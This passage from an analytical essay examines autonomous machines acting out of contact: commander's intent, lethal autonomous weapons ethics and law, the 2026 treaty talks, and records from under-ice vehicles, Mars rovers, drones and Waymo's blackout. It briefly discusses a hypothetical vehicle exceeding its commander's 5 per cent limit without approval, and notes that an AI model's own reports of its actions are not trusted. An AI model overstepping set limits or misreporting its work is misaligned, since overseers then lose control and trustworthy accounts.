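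Most of these percentages come from few runs. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) ran its core missions five times per model, and five successes out of five are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as 57 per cent. But it judged success from flight data and never from the model's own report, which is a good precaution for any machine that reports what it did while out of contact.

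If the model translates the intent before launch, an officer can read the plan and reject it. Nobody can check a plan that the model writes after the link is lost, and the drone has to carry the model on board to write one. Gill's description better fits translation before launch, but the drone with the rucksack in view needs a new plan after it has lost contact.

### Two plans that both fit

How well a plan serves the commander's intent can depend on who is judging the plan. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gave four language models ten commands for managing networked military sensors. In one case, a model did what the command asked but left a gap in the sensors' coverage. Strict scoring counted this as a failure, but it could pass under a looser standard if overall monitoring continued. A commander would have had a view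 about which standard to use, but the command didn't include it.

*Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller, hypothetical example of a machine acting on intent. The paper takes the phrase "meaningful human command" from Devitt, but builds on mission command instead of her advance directives. In the example, an uncrewed vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery. Its commander has chosen a partly hidden route and told it to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

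Hepworth and colleagues describe a vehicle that finds a fallen tree blocking its track. It sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes a detour that adds 7 per cent to the journey. When contact returns, the commander approves. They treat this as the machine equivalent of a subordinate's good initiative, because the vehicle acted on the commander's aims of saving the life, keeping cover and avoiding delay.

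On a 40-minute journey, the detour exceeds the 5 per cent limit by 48 seconds, and most commanders would probably forgive it. But if the commander chose that limit because friendly artillery would start shelling the far end of the route two minutes after the planned arrival, those 48 seconds could kill the patient. The statement of intent is the same in both cases, because it gives the vehicle the limit but not the reason for it.

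Now suppose there are two ways round the tree. A dry riverbed adds 7 per cent to the journey. A lane through a village adds 4 per cent, and its walls hide the vehicle better. Both routes are within the limit and satisfy the stated intent, and the lane is better on every measure the commander gave. But the commander would accept only the riverbed, because a military vehicle between the houses could draw fire onto the families inside them. The order didn't mention villages because a human driver would have known to avoid them without being told.

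A rule against villages would fix this case, but the next one might involve a school, a minefield marked only with painted stones, or a bridge that the commander had promised to another unit. The commander can also have the vehicle describe its plan before it leaves, as Hepworth and colleagues do. If the plan listed the lane as an alternative, the commander could strike it out. This is probably the best available check, but it covers only problems that a person or the software raised while the link was working.

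Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless answer "yes" to the question of whether commander's intent can apply to machines, which Robert Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no". Their main support is the evacuation story, in which they invented both the vehicle's choice and the commander's approval. They acknowledge that researchers measure how well people understand a machine, but that the machine's own understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

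### Keeping the tasks narrow

Corbett would address worries about autonomy by giving the machine specific, closed tasks. A drone that may only visit listed areas, look for listed equipment and report has few chances to misread anyone's purpose. Jules Hurst, in a guide included in a Modern War Institute (2025) collection, proposes a similar rule for recognition software. The software should run unsupervised only if its mistakes would do little harm compared with its benefits, if people could reverse the harm, or if an operator could limit the risk. A drone that photographs the wrong lorry and returns easily meets this rule, provided somebody examines the photograph before anyone fires.

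James Sturim, a retired Air Force colonel writing in the same Modern War Institute journal as Pan, also gives the machine little freedom in practice, though he describes it in grander terms. He imagines a machine waiting for a "go" signal that never comes. Conventional software would halt. Sturim wants software that checks whether its own radio has failed or its operator is hurt, then runs diagnostics, tries other channels or moves to a better position. He compares this to soldiers acting within their commander's intent. But none of these actions is the one that required the signal, and an engineer could program most of them in advance as a fallback.

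The narrower the machine's tasks, the more the case for giving it the commander's intent resembles the case for written orders. Suppose Corbett's drone has four areas to visit and turns back as soon as it recognises something. It can find its first match in any of the four or find nothing, so the mission has five possible runs. The Naval Postgraduate School's search-and-sample mission has 18 possible runs. An officer could list the goals in Corbett's mission, with a next step after each success or failure, and check every branch before launch.

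The two approaches differ only when the machine may choose. If it has five approved tasks and can do any of them in any order, at most once each, there are 326 possible sequences, including doing nothing. With ten tasks there are nearly 10 million. An officer who approved each task may still object to a particular sequence, such as flying low over a village to photograph it just before the artillery starts.

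Hepworth and colleagues reject the narrow version, arguing that a robot limited to a few actions in tightly constrained settings offers a commander little because it can't interpret the intent or plan from it. They have a point, since Corbett's drone would also fly past the rucksack unless someone had put rucksacks on its list. A designer could let the rescue drone follow any clue for up to five minutes, within the agreed height limits and clear of the helicopter route. If it follows the wrong clue, the team loses five minutes of searching. A wrong choice by the evacuation vehicle would be more serious, because it has a patient on board whichever route it takes.

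## The case against lethal decisions by machines out of contact

A wrong choice by the rescue drone wastes a few minutes, but a weapon that picks the wrong target may kill somebody, and nobody can stop it while it is out of contact. Some people would therefore let a machine search, navigate or carry a casualty alone, but not kill. They think a person has to judge the actual target at the time, so a weapon shouldn't choose what to attack when it can't contact anyone.

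Suppose an armed drone has permission to attack tanks in a marked area for an hour. It loses contact after ten minutes and, half an hour later, finds a tank in a village street. The crew are waving a white cloth from the hatch, and a family is sheltering beside the tank. The drone attacks because its software recognises the shape of a tank and the place and time are within the commander's limits.

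Opponents of weapons that make lethal decisions while out of contact argue that an attack by such a weapon is probably illegal by the time it happens. They also argue that the attack wrongs the people it kills, because nobody has considered them, and that there may be nobody to blame for it.

### Facts that change before the strike

Three rules in the law of war apply to these decisions. Distinction requires attackers to tell soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and it protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality limits harm to civilians relative to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

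The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, applies these rules to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It argues that the law binds people, so those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. They can use a machine to measure a shape or a heat signature, but they can't delegate the judgement to it.

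Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge whether its strikes will be lawful without knowing what it will hit, or exactly when and where. In the ICRC's view, each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment the person has to be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. Nobody can do this unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

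A warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature, and will probably still be one in an hour. A house is a military objective only while the enemy is using it, and may stop being one when the soldiers inside leave. A person can stop being a lawful target within a second by raising both hands in surrender. The ICRC therefore thinks it difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons lawfully against people, or against objects that are military objectives only because of their current use.

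The tank in the village shows that a stable type of target isn't always enough. Its crew are surrendering, so an attack would kill people the law protects. Destroying it would also bring less military advantage than before, while putting the family in great danger. An operator watching the video could wait for the family to leave or call off the attack. For this reason the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, and would also limit their targets, duration, area and scale of use.

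This is a strong argument for tight limits, but it doesn't show that a person must judge every target when the weapon attacks. The ICRC itself places the legal judgement before activation. If the facts are very unlikely to change, as with CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that attacked only submarines, a commander can make that judgement in advance and losing the link does little harm. The duty to call off an attack is harder to meet, because a commander who has lost contact can't do it. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, but that reply is weaker when the commander could have used a weapon with a better link, or one that disarms itself when the link fails.

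The roboticist Ronald Arkin has a more basic reply. According to *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016), he holds that armies may use killer robots if fewer people would die than when humans do the fighting. On this view, an army ought to use a machine that is more reliable than soldiers, because more people would die if it refused. Soldiers sometimes shoot because they are afraid of being shot first, whereas a machine has no life to protect and can wait for better evidence.

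Arkin's conclusion is hard to reject if the machine would do better, but that is far from certain. Simpson and Müller note that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects the opposite. Average performance could also mislead a commander. A drone might beat soldiers at telling tanks from lorries in every trial and still be unable to recognise a white cloth raised in surrender. ARI, a US group that campaigns on AI policy, warns that targeting software trained in one setting can give wrong answers with high confidence in another, and that neither the software nor its operators can reliably catch these errors as they happen. If the link is lost, an operator has no chance of noticing them. Arkin's argument therefore needs evidence about how the weapon performs alone, in places like the one where it will fight, including when people surrender.

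### What killing by classification does to the victim

Now suppose the drone makes no mistake. It finds an enemy soldier who is armed, alone and not surrendering, classifies him correctly and kills him. A human soldier could lawfully have shot him, but some philosophers think the drone still wrongs him.

Their argument goes back to Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to someone must be aimed at him "as a subject". Even an enemy should be able to recognise himself as the person we are acting against. Nagel was mainly concerned with whom soldiers may attack. Robert Sparrow extended the requirement to the weapons they use, and later developed the idea in *Robots and Respect*, which he discussed with Ethics & International Affairs (2016).

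On this argument, an autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches a profile, so it doesn't aim at anyone as a subject. The person who launched it didn't have the soldier it kills in mind either, so nobody considered whether he in particular had to die. The ICRC (2022) has a similar ethical concern, that these weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes".

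Greater reliability doesn't answer this argument, because the wrong lies in how the soldier was killed, even if the machine never makes an error. Simpson and Müller question whether people will keep seeing such killings as disrespectful. They accept that many people feel a special horror at the idea of a robot hunting them, and that some might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human. But they expect the horror to fade as robots become familiar, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. Artillery crews also kill people they never see, and few people now think this less respectful than fighting face to face. Nagel himself accepted that what counts as an insult depends partly on convention.

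The appeal to familiarity is the weaker half of this reply, since people can get used to things they were right to object to. The comparison with artillery is harder to answer. A gunner who shells a map square doesn't consider each soldier in it, so an argument that rules out autonomous weapons for this reason seems to rule out much of ordinary warfare. Defenders of the dignity argument can say that an officer at least chose that square at that time, knowing roughly who was there. A commander who sends a drone to a small area for ten minutes has done something similar, though the two cases become less alike as the area and the time grow.

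Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make another form of the objection. They argue that moral reasoning can't be reduced to a set of rules, and that a machine can't act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If the software only carries out people's decisions, those people's reasons are the ones that matter. This is persuasive when somebody has chosen a particular target, but less so when they have chosen only a type of target and left the rest to the weapon.

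The dignity argument also fits poorly with the treaty rule it is often used to support. In *Autonomous weapons*, the ICRC recommends banning weapons that "apply force against persons directly as opposed to against objects". This distinction has a good legal basis, because a tank's status as a lawful target is more stable than a person's. But the dignity argument doesn't support it, because when an autonomous weapon destroys a tank, the three or four people inside also die without anyone having considered them.

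Limits set before launch can't satisfy the dignity argument, because they describe kinds of target, and the argument is that someone must consider the particular person. A target lock could satisfy it, because a weapon that stays on a soldier or tank the operator has already chosen is still carrying out a person's decision after the link fails. The ICRC doesn't consider a weapon autonomous merely because it locks on to a chosen target. But the legal problem remains, because a lock doesn't protect a soldier who then surrenders. A working link doesn't guarantee respect either, since an operator who approves a target in two seconds has hardly considered the person.

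### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom to put on trial when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. In his example, an aircraft run by sophisticated artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. It had reasons for doing so, but none that could justify the attack. His argument runs as follows:

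1. A war can be just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. We can't justly blame the programmers. They built the weapon to learn from experience, so they could neither predict nor control what it would do.
3. We can't justly blame the commander, who is responsible for the orders but not for a subordinate's failure to follow them. A gunner has no such excuse, because a shell doesn't choose.
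4. We can't justly blame the machine. Punishment requires something that can suffer, and a machine that could suffer would be close to a moral agent, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would save nothing morally.
5. Since nobody is left to hold responsible, it is wrong to use the weapon.

Simpson and Müller attack the third step with Sparrow's own comparison. He likens these weapons to child soldiers, who partly understand what they do but not enough to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller agree about the children. But in the case of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, they have no doubt that its leader, Joseph Kony, and the other adults who armed and led the child soldiers are responsible for the killings the children committed. In the same way, someone who lets a learner drive off alone is responsible if the learner crashes. On this view, a weapon's lack of competence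 to choose targets is the reason the commander who launches it is to blame for what it does.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also finds the answer in the chain of command, which already divides responsibility between people at different levels. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does. This guarantees that there is someone to blame, but Sparrow requires that the blame be just. A general who accepts responsibility for a weapon that nobody can predict may look like a scapegoat. Blaming the general is fairer if he or she could have refused to launch and knew enough to judge when to refuse.

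Sparrow's argument depends on the machine's autonomy and doesn't mention a broken link. But contact affects how well the replies work. If the commander could have stopped the attack and didn't, there is an obvious person to blame. Without a link, blame has to rest on decisions from before launch, and whether it is fair depends on what the commander could have foreseen. A commander who knows that the enemy jams every radio in the valley can foresee that nobody will be able to stop the weapon. (Whether a court would convict is a separate question.)

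### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller also question whether every wrongful death needs somebody to blame. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and conditions. A driver who ignores the weight limit is to blame if the bridge collapses, as are builders who put too much sand in the concrete. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroyed a bridge that met every reasonable standard, nobody would be to blame for the deaths. Making the bridge stronger might have been a poor use of money.

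They call the required reliability a "tolerance level" and apply it to weapons. Public authorities would set the level, engineers would have to build weapons that meet it, and commanders would have to use them only in the conditions it assumes. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But a weapon that met the level might still kill, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death.

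The obvious objection is that the civilians never agreed to this risk and that it mainly benefits the other side's soldiers, who stay at home. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing policies, some taken from the philosopher James Lenman, for a population of 20 million. With no policy, each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
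| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than policy E, but it does so by making a million people five times as likely to die as before. Those people could reasonably object. Under policy G nobody's risk rises, although some people gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like G, because the soldiers who stay at home would face no risk and the enemy's civilians would face less risk than they would from a human army.

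This requires that the weapon put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. Simpson and Müller think some weapons could meet both conditions, most obviously in the air, under water, in space and on nearly uninhabited land. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban". In practice, their clearest cases are similar to the places without civilians where the ICRC would permit autonomous weapons.

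Losing contact makes both conditions harder to apply. The first compares the weapon with a human army, but a drone that has lost its link can often hold fire instead. Holding fire isn't always safer for civilians, because the army might then shell their village. But if the army would otherwise wait an hour for a clear signal, the drone has to be compared with waiting. The second condition may require more than Simpson and Müller discuss. If engineers can make a weapon hold fire when it loses contact near civilians, and the mission allows for the delay, a weapon that keeps attacking doesn't have the lowest feasible risk.

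Somebody also has to measure the risk to civilians. Simpson and Müller compare weapons with the malaria drug mefloquine, which can cause hallucinations. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug is safe enough, because that depends on how often they occur among everyone who takes it. Regulators can collect such figures for a drug, but this is much harder for a weapon that attacks out of contact and destroys itself. Nobody may know whether it is killing one civilian or ten for every 100 combatants.

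### Meaningful human control without a link

Many campaigners and governments describe the requirement as "meaningful human control", which means that people understand and influence a weapon enough to be responsible for its effects. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely with two conditions they called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The drone in the village fails this test because the white cloth and the family gave its commander strong reasons to stop, and neither changed what it did. A link could have fixed this by letting a person respond instead. But a drone that reliably recognised surrender and bystanders, and then held fire, would pass without a link. Testers could check this in simulation,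 as with the hospital boundary, by adding a white cloth. They could test a connected weapon the same way, because it would also fail if its operator approved everything.

Tracing requires that at least one of the system's designers or users understand what it can do and know that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. A commander can meet this condition before launch and still meet it after the link is lost. But the condition fails if the weapon keeps learning after launch in ways nobody can anticipate. The ICRC thinks such a weapon would probably be illegal everywhere, because nobody could direct it at a specific target or limit its effects.

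Both conditions can therefore hold without a communications link, at least for a weapon with a narrow task. This won't satisfy anyone who accepts the dignity argument, since even a very responsive machine may kill a person whom nobody has considered. People who agree that humans must keep control can want different things, and the difference matters most when contact is lost.

| What people require | New attacks after the link fails | Closest example |
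|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | None, though the weapon may finish attacking a target a person chose | The 2012 US rule for semi-autonomous weapons |
| A person can intervene | None, because nobody can intervene | Bell, apart from his vetted exceptions |
| A commander sets limits beforehand | Allowed until the limits run out | Deveraux and Carey |

The ICRC's position belongs mostly in the second row. For the weapons it would permit, it wants supervision effective enough for people to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time or, where necessary, a weapon that destroys or disarms itself. It reports that many of today's autonomous weapons are fixed in place, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. A rule requiring the ability to intervene would therefore fit most current practice, but it would restrict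 the long-range loitering weapons that armies want for places where radios don't work.

### A five-second minimum

ARI proposed in 2026 that the US Congress go further than Directive 3000.09 and require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It argues that an operator who doesn't have at least a few seconds will approve the weapon's decision without really assessing it. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to defensive systems that have to react faster. ARI wants human involvement to be the default and full autonomy to be an exception for particular missions.

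The effect on a weapon out of contact would depend on whether the law required approval or only time for a veto. A weapon that needed approval would hold fire, while one that allowed for a veto would wait five seconds and then attack. A commander who expected jamming could also waive the rule before launch, leaving only the preset limits.

ARI says that lost communications provide the strongest operational argument for removing people from the decision, but also make mistakes most dangerous, because nobody can step in. Its proposal would require commanders to give a reason for choosing full autonomy, but wouldn't set a standard for when that reason is good enough.

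### The treaty talks

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

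Governments have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines and bans blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the conference to start formal negotiations on a binding instrument. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported one, according to the campaign's count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

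The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Russia, the United States and Israel resisted, mainly because they didn't want the result to be binding, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). Early on 21 November, the conference compromised by giving the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

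Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But the UN secretary-general had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and the head of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk.

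The ICRC also urged governments to act on a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Supporters could try to negotiate outside the convention, where no single state has a veto. Governments did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines, after the convention had only restricted them. Most states have joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel have not.

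## How machines have behaved when out of contact

People have sent machines out of contact for decades, and what happened to those machines is relevant to all five positions. The most useful records come from machines that returned with their logs and from accidents that outsiders investigated. Companies and armies usually publish weaker evidence, because they choose which flights to describe.

### Under the ice

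Research vehicles that explore the sea beneath Antarctic ice shelves, the floating edges of glaciers, depend heavily on instructions given in advance. Radio doesn't carry far through seawater, and the ice, often hundreds of metres thick, prevents a vehicle in trouble from surfacing to transmit. The University of Gothenburg's vehicle Ran followed a route its team had programmed and navigated itself back to open water, according to The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf*. Ran made several successful dives under the Thwaites Glacier in early 2024, then failed to return from another.

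Britain's National Oceanography Centre had lost a vehicle in much the same way on 16 February 2005. Autosub2 had completed one mission under the Fimbulisen ice shelf. On the next, it stopped beneath 250 metres of ice, some 15 kilometres from the open sea (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007). A beacon on board gave the team its exact position, but the Centre's *The Story of Autosub* explains that nobody could reach it.

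The team knew where Autosub2 was but not why it had stopped. Strutt (2006) concluded in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* that a technical failure had caused the loss. Nobody could examine the vehicle, so the inquiry's estimates were informed guesses. It considered a loss of power and an abort command from the vehicle's own systems equally likely. It put the chance that the fault dated from manufacture or assembly at 52 per cent, and the chance that it came from maintenance at 25 per cent.

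The possible abort matters most for the argument about fallbacks. An Autosub that aborts a mission in open water surfaces, and a ship can collect it. Under an ice shelf, the same response leaves it stuck against the ice. If Autosub2 did abort, it carried out its fallback correctly and was trapped as a result. Theseus, a Canadian vehicle that worked under Arctic ice in 1996, had a fallback better suited to ice. When it missed a homing beacon on its way back, its fault software parked it under the ice, according to Marine Technology Magazine (2016).

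Strutt accepted that the Autosub team's engineering was sound but called the team's lack of a formal risk assessment procedure a major management weakness. The Centre then developed such a procedure for the next vehicle, Autosub3.

### Estimating the risk before launch

*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes how the Centre used the vehicle's faults to estimate its chance of loss under ice, because there had been far too few losses under ice to base an estimate on. Autosub3 had developed 67 faults on earlier missions in open water. For each one, experts estimated the probability that the same fault would cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Outside experts judged the first 63 faults, and the Centre's staff judged the rest.

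The outside experts' average estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle ranged from 0.2 to 7 per cent in open water and from 7 to 39 per cent under an ice shelf. One fault, a network failure that made the vehicle abort and surface, was a nuisance in open water, but the more pessimistic experts put the chance of it causing the vehicle's loss under an ice shelf at 84 per cent.

Brito and Griffiths combined these estimates into a chance of surviving to a distance *r*:

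*S*(*r*) = ∏ (1 − *pᵢ* / *nᵢ*)

The product covers every fault that occurred before distance *r*. Here *pᵢ* is the experts' estimate of the probability that fault *i* would cause the loss of the vehicle, and *nᵢ* is the number of cases in the record that had reached the distance at which fault *i* occurred. If a fault has a 60 per cent chance of causing a loss and 20 cases got that far, the estimated chance of survival falls by 3 per cent.

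On the optimists' figures, the chance of survival fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometres and by only 2 in the next 70. So the team could remove much of the risk by running the vehicle near the ship for the first part of each mission and sending it under the ice only if nothing went wrong. A vehicle that had survived the first 30 kilometres would have about a 98 per cent chance (0.88 ÷ 0.90) of surviving the next 70.

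Before the 2009 expedition to Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier, the Centre's director had to state what risk of losing the vehicle was acceptable for each of four plans.

| Plan | Accepted risk of loss | First estimate, from optimists to pessimists | Distance to monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum science, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum science, sea ice in front of the glacier | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
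| Full science, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full science, sea ice in front of the glacier | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

Every first estimate was far too high. The engineers redesigned a faulty part and excluded that mission's faults from the calculation. They also assumed that the vehicle would complete ten short missions without a fault, and added the monitoring distances in the last column. The plans met the director's limits only after these changes. The improvement was partly real and partly based on assumptions, but unlike a commander's quick signature on a finished map, the procedure could have stopped the expedition.

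Autosub3 went on to travel 510 kilometres under the glacier and came back every time. On mission 431, the most informative, its collision avoidance failed 55 kilometres in and it hit the ice. Its emergency software ended the mission, and the damaged vehicle found its own way to the meeting point in open water. The Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders are meant to make a vehicle do the same, giving up a goal it can no longer pursue and going on to the recovery position. The crew knew what had happened from the logs and the vehicle's dented nose. The Centre's experts put the chance of losing the vehicle in such a collision at 58 per cent.

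The same mission had found a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, and the scientists wanted two more runs to study it. Brito and Griffiths updated the model and estimated a 5 per cent risk for each run, or 9 per cent for both. Their published curve gives 5 per cent only if the 48 kilometres of monitoring count towards the 100 kilometres under the ice. If the vehicle covers the 48 kilometres first and then travels 100 under the ice, the curve gives about 8 per cent for each run and 15 per cent for both. The director approved both runs, and both succeeded.

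That success is weak evidence that the estimates were right, because a vehicle with a 20 per cent risk of loss still returns four times out of five. A long record of safe returns can also mislead. The American vehicle ABE was on its 222nd research dive in 2010 when all contact ceased, as Marine Link reported. Its operators suspected that a glass buoyancy sphere had imploded, but they too had no vehicle to examine.

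### On Mars

A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover as it drives. Controllers send a plan, often for a whole day, and see the results afterwards. They can give NASA's Perseverance a destination and areas to avoid, and leave its software to build a map from camera images and choose a path between the rocks.

NASA engineers reported in 2023 that this software had assessed the route for 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The longest stretch without a person reviewing the route was about 700 metres. Controllers can check such figures against the rover's telemetry and pictures of its tracks. The 88 per cent measures how much of the driving people delegated, but not how often the software chose well. The rover also moves slowly among stationary rocks and can stop at any point without blocking anybody.

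Safe modes have been less reliable. In January 2004, 18 Martian days after landing, the rover Spirit stopped sending useful data. A fault in the software that managed its flash memory kept making its computer restart, more than 60 times in all. The rover should have shut down overnight to save power, but it stayed on and drained its batteries. Controllers eventually got a command through to start it without using the flash memory, and Spirit worked for another six years.

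Spirit's designers had planned for faults and for loss of contact, but the fault disabled part of the planned response. The rover survived because people on Earth still had intermittent contact with it and could work out what was wrong. A machine that nobody could reach might have kept restarting until its batteries were empty.

### Aircraft that didn't follow the procedure

A lost-link procedure makes an aircraft predictable to air traffic controllers only if the aircraft follows it. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. Its operators relied on a programmed procedure for this situation, but the helicopter didn't follow it. It flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before they regained control and landed it. The Navy blamed a software fault.

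Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2017) investigated the loss of control of a small Falcon 8 drone. The pilot was flying it about 30 metres from a ship when it appeared to enter "Come Home High", the mode it uses after losing its link. He tried two other control modes, but the drone didn't respond and came down in the sea. The operator recovered it, and the manufacturer tested the drone, its software and the ground station without finding a fault. Even with a witness and the wreckage, the investigators couldn't determine why the link had failed or why the drone descended instead of coming home.

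Two accidents don't show how often links are lost. To make that rate known, an authority would have to publish the number of lost links and the number of flight hours, using one definition of a lost link for all operators. In the earlier heartbeat example, waiting for five missed signals instead of three cut false alarms about a hundredfold, so two operators with identical radios could report very different rates just because they defined a lost link differently.

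Brito and Griffiths quote US defence figures from 2003 that put the average time between failures at 32 hours for the Predator, 11.3 for the Hunter and 9.1 for the Pioneer. These figures cover failures in general and don't show what the aircraft did next.

### San Francisco in the dark

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had delegated nearly all the driving to its cars, including what to do when traffic lights fail. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but a car may first request confirmation from a remote worker that it can go. These workers advise the cars but don't drive them, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

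A Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars had handled the early part of the blackout without many problems, but that requests for help overloaded the system in the evening as more cars reached junctions without working signals, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests had created a backlog. Axios reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, although Waymo blamed the backlog. Either problem leaves a car at a junction without an answer to its request for help.

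KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That can be enough when cars need help at different times. Suppose all 70 serve San Francisco, each answer takes a minute, and 800 cars are on the road. The operators can then answer each car once every 11.4 minutes. If a car normally has a question every 20 minutes, they have capacity to spare. But if the blackout gives every car the same problem at once, so that each has a question after every five minutes of driving, each car stands still for the other 6.4 minutes of the cycle, even though the operators are working as fast as before.

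Waymo says its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the worst of the outage, and that more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled. But the company had just over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Many cars must therefore have stopped more than once. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because the two figures cover different periods and a car that waited five minutes and then crossed could appear in both.

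The city's account is also the best evidence of harm. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that dispatchers called the company's emergency line 31 times, and KQED found that one waited on hold for 53 minutes. At 5.46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car in front of a fire engine. She told him at 8.24 p.m. that the streets he had listed were clear and that her staff had cleared them before 7, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

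Even these records are incomplete. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, told the state regulator that the city's records couldn't show the full effect on emergency services. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic.

Stopping may be a safe fallback for one car at one junction, but it can fail when two hundred cars do it in the same few streets. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first.

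Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and that the problem was an "operational management failure". Mary Cummings, the engineering professor who wants people in the loop wherever uncertainty is likely, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

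Waymo has increased its capacity to handle large incidents, but has also given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, it moved some crossings from level 5, where a person approves, to a level where the car acts alone. This should shorten the queue. Whether it is safe depends on how often remote workers used to stop cars from making mistakes, and Waymo's account doesn't include that number.

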